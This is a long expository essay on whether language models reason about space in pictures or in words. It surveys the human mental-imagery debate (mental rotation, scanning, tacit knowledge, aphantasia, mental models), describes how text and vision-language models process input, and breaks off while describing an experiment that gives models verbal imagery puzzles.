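# Do Language Models Reason About Space in Pictures or in Words?

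## The question and the terms it needs

Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how they are oriented and what happens to them when they move. A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting each piece from everything before it. Current language models can answer questions about rotated shapes, find routes from a description of the streets, and write programs that build three-dimensional objects. People often solve such problems by picturing them, though psychologists have argued since the 1970s over what that picturing consists of. Language models were first built to work only with text. Many now accept images as well, and some generate them, so it is unclear whether anything inside them works like a picture.

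An L-shaped figure on a grid has three squares in a column at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), and a fourth at (1, 0) that forms its foot. The task is to turn the figure 90 degrees anticlockwise about its corner square. One method is to apply the rule (x, y) → (−y, x) to each square's coordinates. The corner stays at (0, 0), the rest of the column moves to (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), and the foot moves to (0, 1). The other is to picture the L tipping to the left until its column lies flat and its foot points up.

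```
before        after
X . .         . . .
X . .         . . X
X X .         X X X
```

Both methods give the same four squares, so a correct answer alone does not reveal which one produced it.

A single computer program can contain both. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) built a simulation of human mental imagery that stored an object's appearance as pairs of numbers, a distance and an angle for each point, and displayed the object as dots by filling cells in a matrix. The program could turn the object by shifting the dots around a pivot in small steps, or by wiping the matrix and redrawing the object from changed angles. Either method leaves the dots in the same place, but small steps take longer for a larger turn, while a redraw should take about as long for any angle.

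The psychologist John Anderson generalised the point in an argument that *The Body of Evidence* sets out. An encoding step E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a transformation T changes that representation, and a decoding step D turns the result into a response R, so R = D(T(E(S))). An experimenter who has only behavioural data observes only S and R. Suppose a translation f turns every picture into a list of coordinates, and its inverse f⁻¹ turns the list back into the picture with nothing lost. A second system could encode with fE, transform with fTf⁻¹ and decode with Df⁻¹. Each f⁻¹ cancels an f, leaving D(T(E(S))), so the system that works on coordinates gives the same responses as the one that works on pictures.

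The condition "with nothing lost" is not always met. In a commentary printed with Kosslyn and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird described a cup to the right of a saucer, with the saucer to the left of a plate. This description leaves the order of the cup and plate open, but a layout has to put one of them first. Answers to problems that leave something open can therefore sometimes distinguish the two kinds of system, but answers about the L cannot, because its coordinates leave nothing open.

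### Pictorial and propositional formats

The content of a representation is what it represents, and its format is how it represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* gives the example of a red apple on a green table, which a picture and a sentence can both represent. Many parts of the picture represent parts of the scene, but very few parts of the sentence do.

A representation has a **pictorial format** if its parts stand in the same spatial relations as the parts of the thing shown. Kosslyn and colleagues' test is whether parts of the representation represent parts of the thing. In an example they take from the philosopher Ned Block, the rear portion of an image of a car represents the rear of the car, but the "my" in "my car" represents no part of the car. A **propositional format** consists of symbols that state relations, as in sentences and logical formulas.

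Coordinates describe a figure as sentences do, even though they carry exact geometry. The pair (0, 2) means that there is a filled square no steps across and two steps up, which is true or false of a given figure. The "2" is not written above the "1" to show that one square is above another. The four pairs still describe the same L if they are shuffled, whereas shuffling the pieces of a drawing would destroy the L. A program with the line "fill column 0 from row 0 to row 2" is also a description, because it specifies where the squares go without showing them.

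Psychologists have long used "proposition" in this wide sense. Allan Paivio, whom *Conceivability and possibility* quotes, compared propositions to natural-language statements but took them to be abstract structures not tied to any of the senses. Geoffrey Hinton, later a central figure in neural networks, proposed an example in another commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues. He described mental images as "nonlinguistic structural descriptions", in which nodes stand for objects and their parts, labelled links stand for the three-dimensional relations between them, and numerical parameters give the details. The system rotates an object by changing the parameters, without using a grid of dots. A file that describes a 3D scene by listing a position and an angle for each part closely resembles such a description. The file remains propositional even when a model corrects it in a render-and-check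 loop, writing code, looking at pictures of the result and revising the code.

Depicting and describing are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Thomas Moran of Xerox, commenting on the same 1979 paper, argued that a representation consists of a data structure together with the operations on it, and that it makes no sense to discuss the data structure alone. For example, a list of coordinates behaves much like a picture if the only operation on it is to step from one filled square to its neighbour. Moran concluded that no technical line separates depicting from describing. Johnson-Laird criticised the claim that all thought is propositional. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, handles only strings of symbols and can carry out any well-defined procedure, so at that level the claim is trivially true. It is also trivially true of any language model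 on a digital chip. The claim is informative only at a higher level of description, where we can ask whether the steps that solve a spatial problem use nearness and distance within the representation or operate on symbols that name them.

**Spatial imagery** is imagining positions, orientations and movements. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, distinguish it from object imagery, which covers colour, texture and fine pictorial detail. Turning the L requires spatial imagery at most, since its colour makes no difference. Shape is harder to classify. Hayashi and Hirata count it as object imagery, but the positions of the L's four squares, which are spatial, determine its shape.

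A layout can also be more definite than a sentence but less definite than a picture. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* (Sima, Schultheis and Barkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with two premises from research on human reasoning: A is left of B, and B is right of C. The premises do not settle the order of A and C. A mental model, in Johnson-Laird's sense, specifies one order, such as A C B, but no distances. A mental image has to specify the distances too. If a language model held something like a mental model in this sense, "pictures or words" would describe the choice poorly.

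### How the models take in and produce information

A **text-only model** is a language model that is trained only on text and takes only text as input. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads let every position draw on the positions before it, and further arithmetic reworks the result. The vectors that pass from layer to layer are the model's internal states. The model computes its next token from the final state at the last position, adds that token to the input and repeats the procedure. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes this loop. A text-only model receives the L as a string of digits, commas and brackets.

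Many models write out a **chain of thought**, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Every token a model writes goes back in as input, so a line such as "(0, 2) goes to (−2, 0)" stays available for later steps. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) measured how much this can matter. They gave models verbal instructions for combining letters and shapes, asked what the result looked like, and had people rate the answers on a five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.35 at its high reasoning setting and 2.04 at its minimal one.

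The written chain is only part of the computation. Between tokens, the model also computes with internal states that do not appear in the text and need not resemble words. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by manipulating the helices, somewhat as one adds hours on a clock face. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, an addition module that manipulates circular representations of numbers. A helix of numbers is geometric, but it is neither a picture of a scene nor a sentence, so finding geometric structure inside a model does not by itself show that the model uses imagery.

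A **vision-language model** joins a language model, its **backbone**, to an image encoder. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. The encoder turns small patches of the image into vectors, a projector converts these into the kind of vector the backbone accepts, and the system places them before the text vectors. The backbone then processes all the vectors as one sequence and produces text. In the model they studied, an image takes up 575 positions in that sequence.

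Some of the image's spatial structure survives this treatment. The encoder's output starts as a grid, which the system flattens into a list. The model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) also merges each s × s block of neighbouring patches into one vector, leaving 1/s² as many vectors. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists preserving local spatial context among a projector's requirements. Each vector that reaches the backbone still corresponds to a place in the image, though according to *ConvCue* (2026) it may also carry information from the surroundings. This does not establish whether the backbone goes on using the spatial arrangement.

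A vision-language model is not a text-only model, even when its prompt is plain text. As McCarty and Morales note, developers often keep training the encoder and the language model together on interleaved text and images, so training on pictures may have changed the weights that process the plain text.

A **unified model** both reads and generates images and text. Some unified models convert an image into discrete tokens and predict them one after another. Others, now widely used, predict text token by token but generate an image by starting from noise and refining it, as in diffusion and flow matching. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, built a version that takes in raw image patches without a pretrained image encoder. They warn that a shared interface is not evidence that reading and generating images help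 each other. When both tasks ran through the same layers, joint training raised the average score on vision-centred and spatial tests from 60.72 to 61.77 but made the generated images worse. When all image processing had its own branch, joint training improved the generated images but lowered the spatial average from 59.54 to 57.49. A third arrangement, which gave only image generation a separate branch, avoided the trade-off.

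### Three questions in one

The question of whether a language model reasons about space in pictures or in words combines three questions: which form of input the model handles best, what format its internal states have, and whether pictures made during reasoning help.

The question about input requires matched problems, in which the model performs the same turn on an L given as four pairs of numbers in one trial and as an image in another. A gap in accuracy shows which form suits the model, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside, because the trials differ in more than format. The coordinates give the location of every square, whereas the encoder has to extract those locations from the image, and if it fails, the answer suffers no matter how the backbone works. The working format can also differ from the input format. The 1979 simulation started from stored numbers and turned dots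 in a matrix. The reverse can happen too. McCarty and Morales cite work by Tartaglini and colleagues in which pictorial information from an input image gave way to linguistic representation early in the language model.

To learn the format of a model's internal states, researchers have to examine the states themselves. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict something, such as an object's position, from the states. They can also perform an **ablation**, which removes one component or one direction in the states to see what depends on it. McCarty and Morales describe three explanations such work might find for a model's success on an imagery task. The reasoning might be propositional throughout, as they expect in a model with no image training. It might be propositional but draw on visual knowledge that the model gained from image training and holds in a language-like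 form. Or the model might construct and manipulate something pictorial.

Naghashyar and colleagues compared the backbone's features, meaning directions in the internal states that respond to a recognisable kind of content, before and after training on images. They selected features that became more active on questions about left, right, above or behind, excluded those that merely reacted to the wording, and traced the rest to a small group of attention heads in the middle layers. Ablation supported the view that the model uses these features. This is good evidence that spatial relations have identifiable places in the network, but weak evidence about their format, since a system of propositions would also need a feature for "left of". Showing that the format is pictorial would require evidence that neighbouring places in the scene have neighbouring counterparts in the internal states, and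 that the computation depends on this arrangement.

The pictures in the remaining question are **intermediate images**, which a model or a tool draws, renders or generates during the reasoning and the model then receives as input. The natural test is to run the same model with and without them. Comparisons involving unified models need care, because two models may differ in many other ways. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) therefore compares more than 30 unified models with the vision-language models they are based on, and includes trials in which the model generates an image before it answers.

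A poor result can still mean either that the pictures were bad or that the model used them badly. Hayashi and Hirata gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a tool that rotates and renders figures built from cubes, so the model didn't have to draw them itself. They then asked it which of three figures could not be a rotation of a given one. The model scored 50% without the tool and between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs with it, even though the renders were accurate. Accuracy reached 97.5% only when the tool could reset matching objects to the same standard view, which reduced the problem to comparing flat images.

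None of this establishes what the internal format is. A system that reasons in symbols could still profit from a diagram, just as a surveyor who works entirely by formula may catch a mistake by looking at a sketch. Conversely, a system with picture-like states might gain nothing from an image that duplicates what it already has.

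## How people reason about space

Most people who turn the L in their heads will say they see it tip over. We can learn from this what they imagine, but little about the format in which their brains represent it. Psychologists therefore measured how long people take to solve spatial problems, and later studied the brain itself.

### Turning objects and scanning maps

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation, by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was also a mirror image of the other. Subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". Because the different objects were mirror images,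 subjects couldn't tell them apart by spotting a feature that only one of them had.

For matching pairs, response times rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to 4 to 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. That is a rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Subjects made errors on only 3.2% of trials. All eight said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

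Half of the matching pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page and half by a rotation in depth. A rotation in the plane only tilts the drawing, while a rotation in depth changes it, shortening some edges and revealing hidden faces. Subjects took no longer with depth rotations, although someone who could only turn a flat picture would struggle with them. This means the subjects were turning a representation of a solid object, so a picture theory of rotation needs more than a flat image of the page.

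The case for mental imagery is based on how long people take to rotate a figure in their minds. Their times rise with the angle, as they would if people turned the figure in small steps. Applying a rule to the figure's coordinates would not take longer for larger angles, so people probably pass through the intermediate orientations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this was hard to reconcile with the digital-computer model of the mind, which was then central to cognitive science. But this conclusion about the process supports a pictorial format only if pictures alone have to turn gradually, and critics later challenged that premise.

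In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) looked for a similar effect of distance. Eleven students memorised a map of a fictional island until they could draw each of its seven landmarks to within 0.64 cm of its location. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark, heard the name of another and imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line. They pressed a button when it arrived. Distance and response time correlated at 0.97 across the 21 pairs of landmarks.

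A list of sentences might produce a similar result. *Theories of Mental Representation*, a textbook chapter, describes such an island in sentences like "The tree is south of the grass" and suggests that a longer scan might pass through more sentences. Another experiment by Kosslyn and his co-authors, which used letters spaced along a line, partly answers this. Scans took longer when the distance was greater and when there were more letters in between. The two effects were independent, and distance mattered even with no letters in between. A plain ordered list would produce only the effect of the number of letters.

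Kosslyn and colleagues also ran the island task with students who did not have to consult their mental images. These students focused on the first landmark, then decided as fast as they could whether the second was on the map at all. The correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance matters only when people scan an image, and that the effect did not come from an underlying list or network. The second conclusion is a little hasty, because deciding whether a lake is on the island requires no path from the hut to the lake, so a network of sentences might show no distance effect here either. The result also gave their main critic an argument, because it showed that the distance effect depended on what the experimenter had asked people to do.

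### Tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery: In search of a theory*, accepts the response times but explains them differently. He argues that asking people to imagine scanning a map amounts to asking them to simulate looking at a real one. They know, even if they cannot put it into words, that looking from one place to another takes longer when the places are further apart, and they reproduce the delay. On this account, the response times reflect what people know about seeing, and the explanation does not depend on the format of the image.

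Pylyshyn illustrates this with a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses spell English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so an engineer could study the wiring for years without finding the reason for it. The same box could transmit another language and show a different pattern. Pylyshyn therefore proposes testing whether an effect comes from beliefs about the task by changing the beliefs or the task. If it does, the effect should change in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs. He calls such an effect cognitively penetrable.

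To apply the test to maps, Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each location, where switching on one light switched off another. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit place. Their response time did not depend on the distance between the lights. One could object that the task did not require people to scan across the map, though Pylyshyn would say that this is his point. His other experiment is harder for the picture theory to explain. People focused on one place in their image, then on a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. They had to use the image and attend to both places, but distance still did not affect their response time. If people can either scan across an image or jump between places, the time they take when they scan is poor evidence about the format of the image.

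People can know what seeing is like without knowing anything about psychology experiments, so Pylyshyn's account can still hold even though Kosslyn's subjects failed to guess the hypothesis. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) provide a better reply to Pylyshyn. They found that the rates at which people scanned visible displays correlated highly with the rates at which they scanned mental images. A vague belief that scanning further takes longer would not produce so close a match. But Pylyshyn allows people to draw on finer skills in their simulations, such as estimating when a moving object will arrive, so the match narrows his account without refuting it.

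Mental rotation is harder for Pylyshyn to explain than mental scanning. Shepard and Metzler asked people for fast, accurate answers and did not tell them to imagine a rotation, so anyone with a quicker method had good reason to use it instead of acting out a slow turn for several seconds. Pylyshyn had argued in 1981 that changes in the instructions and the task alter rotation as well as scanning. That shows that beliefs and goals play some part in rotation, but not that they account for the whole delay.

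In *Mental imagery doesn't work like that* (2003), Kosslyn's side complained that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and that it was unclear what theory Pylyshyn was proposing. The complaint has some merit. Pylyshyn defends a "null hypothesis" that thinking in images uses the same representations as any other thinking and differs only in being about how things look. He admits that "in my heart of hearts" he does not believe it, but he defends it because he thinks nobody has yet said clearly how else the two differ.

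### Finding something new in an image

Other experiments test whether people can find things in a mental image that they did not knowingly put there. A drawing of the duck-rabbit can be seen as either animal, whatever the artist intended, because the same long shape can be a beak or a pair of ears. If a mental image is like a drawing, someone who has seen only the duck should be able to picture the figure again and find the rabbit.

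Chambers and Reisberg (1985), in *Can Mental Images Be Ambiguous?*, briefly showed people the duck-rabbit figure, then asked them to form an image of it and find the other interpretation. The participants had practised on other ambiguous figures, so they knew what sort of thing to look for, but none of them succeeded. When they then drew the figure from memory, all of them found the second animal in their drawings. They had therefore remembered the information needed to see it, but could use it on paper and not in their heads. Chambers and Reisberg took this as evidence that a mental image, unlike a picture, comes with its interpretation built in.

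Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) replied in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*. They read out instructions such as "Imagine a capital D, turn it a quarter turn to the left, and put a capital J underneath." Many people recognised an umbrella, although the instructions didn't mention one. So people can discover at least some new things in a mental image. McCarty and Morales based the task they gave to language models on puzzles of this kind.

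The two results are compatible because the umbrella task requires people to assemble simple parts and recognise the whole, while the duck-rabbit task requires them to undo an existing interpretation and, in particular, to swap the front of the head for the back. Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992) found in *Mental Images Can Be Ambiguous* that some people could reverse the duck-rabbit in imagination when they had suitable hints. A mental image seems to include which way round the object is and what its parts are. This is evidence against the view that images are uninterpreted pictures, which few researchers have held, but a picture with labels attached would behave in much the same way.

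### Why response times leave the format open

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, described such a system, in which arrays of coloured dots are linked to strings of words. He did not find it plausible, but wanted to show that even a crude picture theory survives the usual objections, and that propositional theories survive the usual objections to them. Both survive because, as with D(T(E(S))), a different choice of processes can make up for a different choice of format.

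His example is the time people take to decide whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. A pictorial model stores the letter as a matrix of 1s and 0s, rotates the matrix by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and counts how many cells match a stored upright copy. A propositional model stores an R as six line segments and statements that give their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of their key points relative to the letter's axis. It changes the number for direction by the same small amount at each step, then compares the statements with those for an upright R. Both models take longer when the tilt is larger, and both give the same answers.

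Anderson points out that rotating in small steps is as arbitrary in the matrix model as in the propositional one. The propositional model could change the angle from 0 to 90 degrees in one step, but a program that can turn an array slightly can also redraw it at the final angle, as Kosslyn's own simulation could. Gradual turning is an assumption about process in both models, so the straight line in Shepard and Metzler's data cannot be used to decide between the two formats.

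Anderson acknowledges that, in the general case, the proof requires the imitating model to complete both translations and the original operation in the time the original model takes for the operation alone. He allowed this because too little was known about the brain to rule it out. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Hayes-Roth is right where speed or effort is limited. If the translation would take longer than people have, the imitation fails and behaviour is evidence against the imitating model, but making this argument requires some knowledge of the underlying machinery.

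Anderson wrote that it would be unreasonable to keep doubting the existence of mental images if someone found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that matched the picture of an object. He thought such a discovery unlikely. The physiological evidence of the time concerned which hemisphere handles which tasks, and the right hemisphere could hold propositions about shape as easily as it could hold images.

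### What the visual cortex adds

The brain contains something like Anderson's grid. In the early visual cortex, at the back of the head, neighbouring points in the field of view activate neighbouring patches of tissue. Building on this, Kosslyn argues in *Mental Images and the Brain* that early visual cortex supports depictive (pictorial) representations in perception, and that if it also plays a functional role in imagery, then imagery does not rely only on the kind of representation that underlies language.

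There is good evidence that imagery reaches this cortex. Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026), in *Spiking the Mind*, review studies that read what people are imagining from patterns of brain activity. In one, researchers could distinguish many of the paintings people were imagining from the pattern of preferred edge orientations across early visual cortex alone. In several others, imagining a thing and seeing it produced patterns that shared information. Based on such work, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015) describe imagery as a depictive representation that functions like a weak form of perception.

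Kosslyn's argument depends mostly on the word "functional" in his premise, since activity in a region may be a by-product of processing elsewhere. Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery* (1999) by aiming magnetic pulses at early visual cortex to disrupt it. The pulses impaired people's comparisons of striped patterns, whether they were looking at the patterns or imagining them. Evidence from brain damage, however, suggests that imagery does not need early visual cortex. Patients typically lose imagery after damage to the left inferior temporal lobe, further along the visual pathway, and not after damage to early visual cortex. If imagery depended on a picture in early visual cortex, patients with damage there should be unable to imagine anything in the damaged part of the map.

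Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose that imagery reshapes background activity in the early visual cortex, mainly by suppressing some of it, without driving the neurons there as a visible object would. During imagery, signals run backwards, from frontal areas towards the visual areas, and such feedback connections mostly adjust neurons that are already firing. Researchers have never recorded individual neurons firing in a person's early visual cortex during imagery, and brain scans measure such firing only indirectly. Suppressing activity can also create a spatial pattern, so the proposal does not rule out a pictorial format, but it does undermine the simple idea that imagining is seeing in reverse.

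In *The heterogeneity of mental representation: Ending the imagery debate*, Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) conclude that people do not always rely on propositional representations and can also use at least one other format, a depictive one. This is a more modest claim than the subtitle suggests. The evidence supports it reasonably well for imagining stripes and paintings, but leaves open which format people use for a given spatial problem. Early visual cortex may not be the important region for mental rotation. In an experiment that Koenig-Robert and colleagues cite, people took longer over mental rotation after watching prolonged motion, which implicates neurons that detect movement.

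### Blindness, brain damage and aphantasia

People blind from early in life appear to rotate shapes mentally, which suggests that mental rotation doesn't require visual pictures. In *Mental Rotation by the Blind*, Marmor and Zaback (1976) had people feel pairs of shapes and judge whether they were the same or mirror images. Those blind from early in life were slower and less accurate than blindfolded sighted people, but both groups took longer as the angle between the shapes increased. In *The Role of Vision in "Visual Imagery" Experiments*, Kerr (1983) found that people born blind also took longer to mentally scan greater distances on a layout they had learned by touch.

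These findings suggest that reasoning about space does not require vision. The format could still be pictorial, since an array built up through touch could preserve spatial relations as well as one built up through sight. The findings also challenge Pylyshyn's version of the tacit knowledge account, because someone who has never seen cannot be simulating what seeing is like. The account would have to include what feeling or reaching is like, and it would then be hard to say which experiences it excludes.

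Farah, Hammond and colleagues (1988), in *Visual and Spatial Mental Imagery*, studied a man known as L.H., whose temporal and occipital lobes were damaged in a car accident. He did badly at recalling how things look, such as an object's colour, the length of an animal's tail or the shape of an American state. He performed normally at mentally rotating letters and three-dimensional forms, scanning an image and recalling where the states lie relative to one another. Levine, Warach and Farah (1985) had described the reverse case in *Two Visual Systems in Mental Imagery*. Their patient, whose damage was higher up, towards the parietal lobe, could describe how things looked but not where familiar landmarks were. Because each ability can survive without the other, the results probably can't be explained by one set of tasks being harder. Hayashi and Hirata apply this division between object imagery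 and spatial imagery to language models. Mental rotation, long the standard example of visual imagery, counts as spatial imagery under this division.

People with aphantasia report few or no voluntary visual images, in most cases throughout their lives. In *The Blind Mind*, Keogh and Pearson (2018) tested whether these people lack images or only describe them differently, using a method that does not depend on descriptions. When one eye sees a red pattern and the other a green one, people mostly see one colour at a time, and they are more likely to see red if they have just imagined it. Imagining a colour had almost no such effect in people with aphantasia.

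People with aphantasia still seem to have close to normal spatial abilities. Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Aphantasia Through Drawing*, asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour than those without, but placed the objects just as accurately. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but More Accurate Mental Rotation Performance in Aphantasia*, gave a large group two mental rotation tasks, one with block figures like Shepard and Metzler's and one with human figures. People with aphantasia were slower than the comparison group but made fewer errors. They mostly reported analytic strategies, such as comparing parts, while the comparison group mostly reported mentally turning the whole object.

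In both groups, response times rose linearly with the angle. This is a serious problem for the original inference, because Shepard and Metzler took that pattern as a sign of mental rotation, yet it also appears in people who say they picture nothing and often say they rotate nothing. The result is what we would expect from Anderson's argument, though people's reports of their strategies deserve the same caution as any other introspection.

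People with aphantasia may have something image-like that never becomes conscious, so we can't yet conclude that they solve these problems in propositions. In *Imageless Imagery in Aphantasia Revealed by Early Visual Cortex Decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, as accurately as they could for people with ordinary imagery. But the patterns matched those produced by seeing the same things only in people with ordinary imagery. So a brain region laid out like a map can hold information about what someone is trying to imagine, even when the person experiences no image and the region encodes the information differently than it does during sight.

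### Models that are neither pictures nor sentences

Johnson-Laird and others hold that people reason about space with mental models, which are neither pictures nor sentences. Khemlani, Bio and Trafton set out the theory's main assumptions in *An integrated cognitive model of visuospatial relation tracking*. A spatial model contains one token for each object and arranges the tokens as the objects are arranged. It cannot contain a contradiction, so people have to build another model to consider another possibility. They draw conclusions by inspecting the arrangement, without using rules of logic. Symbols attached to the tokens represent things that no arrangement can show, such as "not".

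Suppose that the fork is to the left of the scissors and the spoon is to the right of the scissors. The computer implementation of the theory, mReasoner, builds this:

```
fork   scissors   spoon
```

The program can then read from its model that the fork is to the left of the spoon, which neither premise states. A system of propositions would need a rule to reach that conclusion, such as "if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C". The new version builds the same kind of model from a photograph. An object detector finds the items, and the program lays a grid over the picture, puts each label in a cell, and deletes the empty rows and columns. The resulting model omits colours and outlines, and usually distances.

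The best evidence for models over rules comes from problems on which the two theories predict opposite orders of difficulty. Byrne and Johnson-Laird (1989), in *Spatial Reasoning*, used table settings. In one kind of problem, the knife is right of the plate, the spoon is left of the plate, the fork is in front of the spoon and the cup is in front of the knife. Where is the fork relative to the cup? Only one layout fits:

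```
spoon   plate   knife
fork            cup
```

In another kind, the plate is right of the knife, the spoon is left of the plate, the fork is in front of the spoon and the cup is in front of the plate. Two layouts fit, and the fork is left of the cup in both:

```
spoon   knife   plate        knife   spoon   plate
fork            cup                  fork    cup
```

The second problem should be easier for people who reason by rules, because a premise already states that the spoon is left of the plate, whereas the first problem requires an extra step to relate the spoon to the knife. It should be harder for people who build layouts, because it requires two layouts. People found the second problem harder, which suggests that they build layouts. The result is not conclusive, because the second problem also contains an irrelevant premise about the plate and the knife, which may have distracted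 them.

If people reason with bare layouts, vivid detail should not help and might get in the way. Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2002), in *Visual Imagery Can Impede Reasoning*, gave people inferences with the same logical form but different relations. Some relations, such as above and below, were easy to picture and to lay out in space. Others, such as cleaner and dirtier, were easy to picture but hard to lay out. The rest, such as smarter and dumber, were hard both to picture and to lay out. People were slowest with relations that were easy to picture but hard to lay out. When told that the dog is cleaner than the cat and the ape is dirtier than the cat, they apparently pictured dirty animals, although they only needed to place three tokens in a row.

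Knauff and May (2006), in *Mental Imagery, Reasoning, and Blindness*, repeated the comparison with people blind from birth and found that the visual relations did not slow them down. This makes it much less likely that "cleaner" and "dirtier" are just awkward words to reason with. Sighted people seem to form pictures here out of habit, which slows their reasoning.

How much a spatial model differs from an image depends on what "image" means. Sima and colleagues compare mental model theory with Kosslyn's later work, which distinguishes a visual image from a spatial image made up of points, and find that the spatial image and the mental model have much in common. A model that preserves left-to-right order is pictorial with respect to order, but it omits distance. That makes the island map findings hard to explain, because people who had memorised the map could clearly keep track of distances.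 The theory can accommodate this, since mReasoner has a setting that preserves the empty space between objects, but it does not predict when people will represent distance.

### The part that language plays

Language may still help with spatial problems even if people do not solve them in sentences, and its effect sometimes shows in how they perform. Kosslyn and colleagues report that people scan images equally fast in either direction. They also report that in an earlier experiment, people who had memorised verbal descriptions of pictures found it easier to go from left to right, the direction in which they read.

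The strongest claim for language comes from studies of reorientation, in which people who have lost their bearings work out which way they are facing. An experimenter hides an object in a corner of a rectangular room, then blindfolds the subject and turns them around until they are disoriented. In a plain room, diagonally opposite corners look alike because each has a long wall on the same side, but painting one wall blue makes it possible to tell them apart. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, had adults search a room with one blue wall while repeating speech aloud as they heard it. The adults went to the two matching corners about equally often. When they had to clap back a rhythm instead, they used the blue wall to choose the right corner. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues proposed that people need language to combine the shape of the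 room with the colour of the wall in a single thought, such as "left of the blue wall".

Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?*, showed that the effect is fragile. Adults who were repeating speech still used the coloured wall if they had received explicit instructions about the task or were in a larger room. A nonverbal spatial task interfered at least as much as repeating speech did. The original result may therefore reflect the load of doing two things at once in a small room, where people hadn't paid much attention to the wall. Animals without language can also use a coloured wall to reorient themselves, so language cannot be the only way to combine the two kinds of information.

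A lasting difference in language may matter more than a few minutes of interference. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an Emerging Sign Language Reveals That Language Supports Spatial Cognition*, tested deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had developed within a few decades. People who had learned the language early in its history signed left and right less consistently than those who had learned it later, and they were worse at finding a hidden object after being disoriented. The groups also differed in age and schooling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The result fits the idea that a settled expression for a spatial relation helps people notice and remember the relation, which would be useful whether they then reason with a sentence, a layout or a picture.

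## Imagery tasks solved from text alone

Finke, Pinker and Farah's puzzles are read aloud and answered in words, but psychologists have mostly assumed that people solve them visually. Finke wrote in 1990 that solving them without pictorial imagery was "virtually impossible". McCarty and Morales quote that remark and test it on language models, which receive the instructions and reply as text. If a system without pictorial imagery can name the object described, Finke was wrong that the task requires such imagery, even if people do use it.

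### How words could lead to an umbrella

In the umbrella puzzle, the solver imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom centre. The solver can do all of this with coordinates. If the D's straight stroke runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and its curve reaches out to (1, 1), the rule that turned the L, (x, y) → (−y, x), moves the top of the stroke to (−2, 0) and the furthest point of the curve to (−1, 1). The stroke now lies flat with the curve above it, like a dome. The middle of the stroke is at (−1, 0), so the J's straight stem hangs from there, with its hook at the bottom.

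The solver still has to name the object. On the pictorial account, people recognise it in their mental image as they would in a drawing. But "a dome on a stem with a hooked end" is roughly how someone might describe an umbrella after forgetting the word, so a model that has read many descriptions of umbrellas might name the object from that phrase without a picture.

This method is harder to use on other puzzles. In one that McCarty and Morales devised, two lowercase o's sit side by side, just touching. A third o rests on top of them in the centre, and a lowercase v touches the bottom. Acceptable answers include balloons, a bouquet and ice cream. The phrase "three circles above a point" fits all of these and many other things. The quality of each answer depends on the sizes of the parts and how closely they fit together, which a drawing would show but the phrase leaves out.

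### The experiment

McCarty and Morales used 60 puzzles: 12 from the 1989 experiment and 48 they wrote themselves, so that the new ones could not have been in the models' training data. They tried to keep the object unrecognisable until the last instruction. The older puzzles may well be in the training data, but the models did not reliably solve those either, so memory alone poorly explains their scores.

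One hundred adults recruited online each attempted 15 of the puzzles. They heard the instructions as recordings ("Imagine a B, as in Bravo"), because a letter printed on the screen might have influenced the one they imagined. They could replay a recording as often as they liked but were asked not to draw. The models received the same puzzles in writing.

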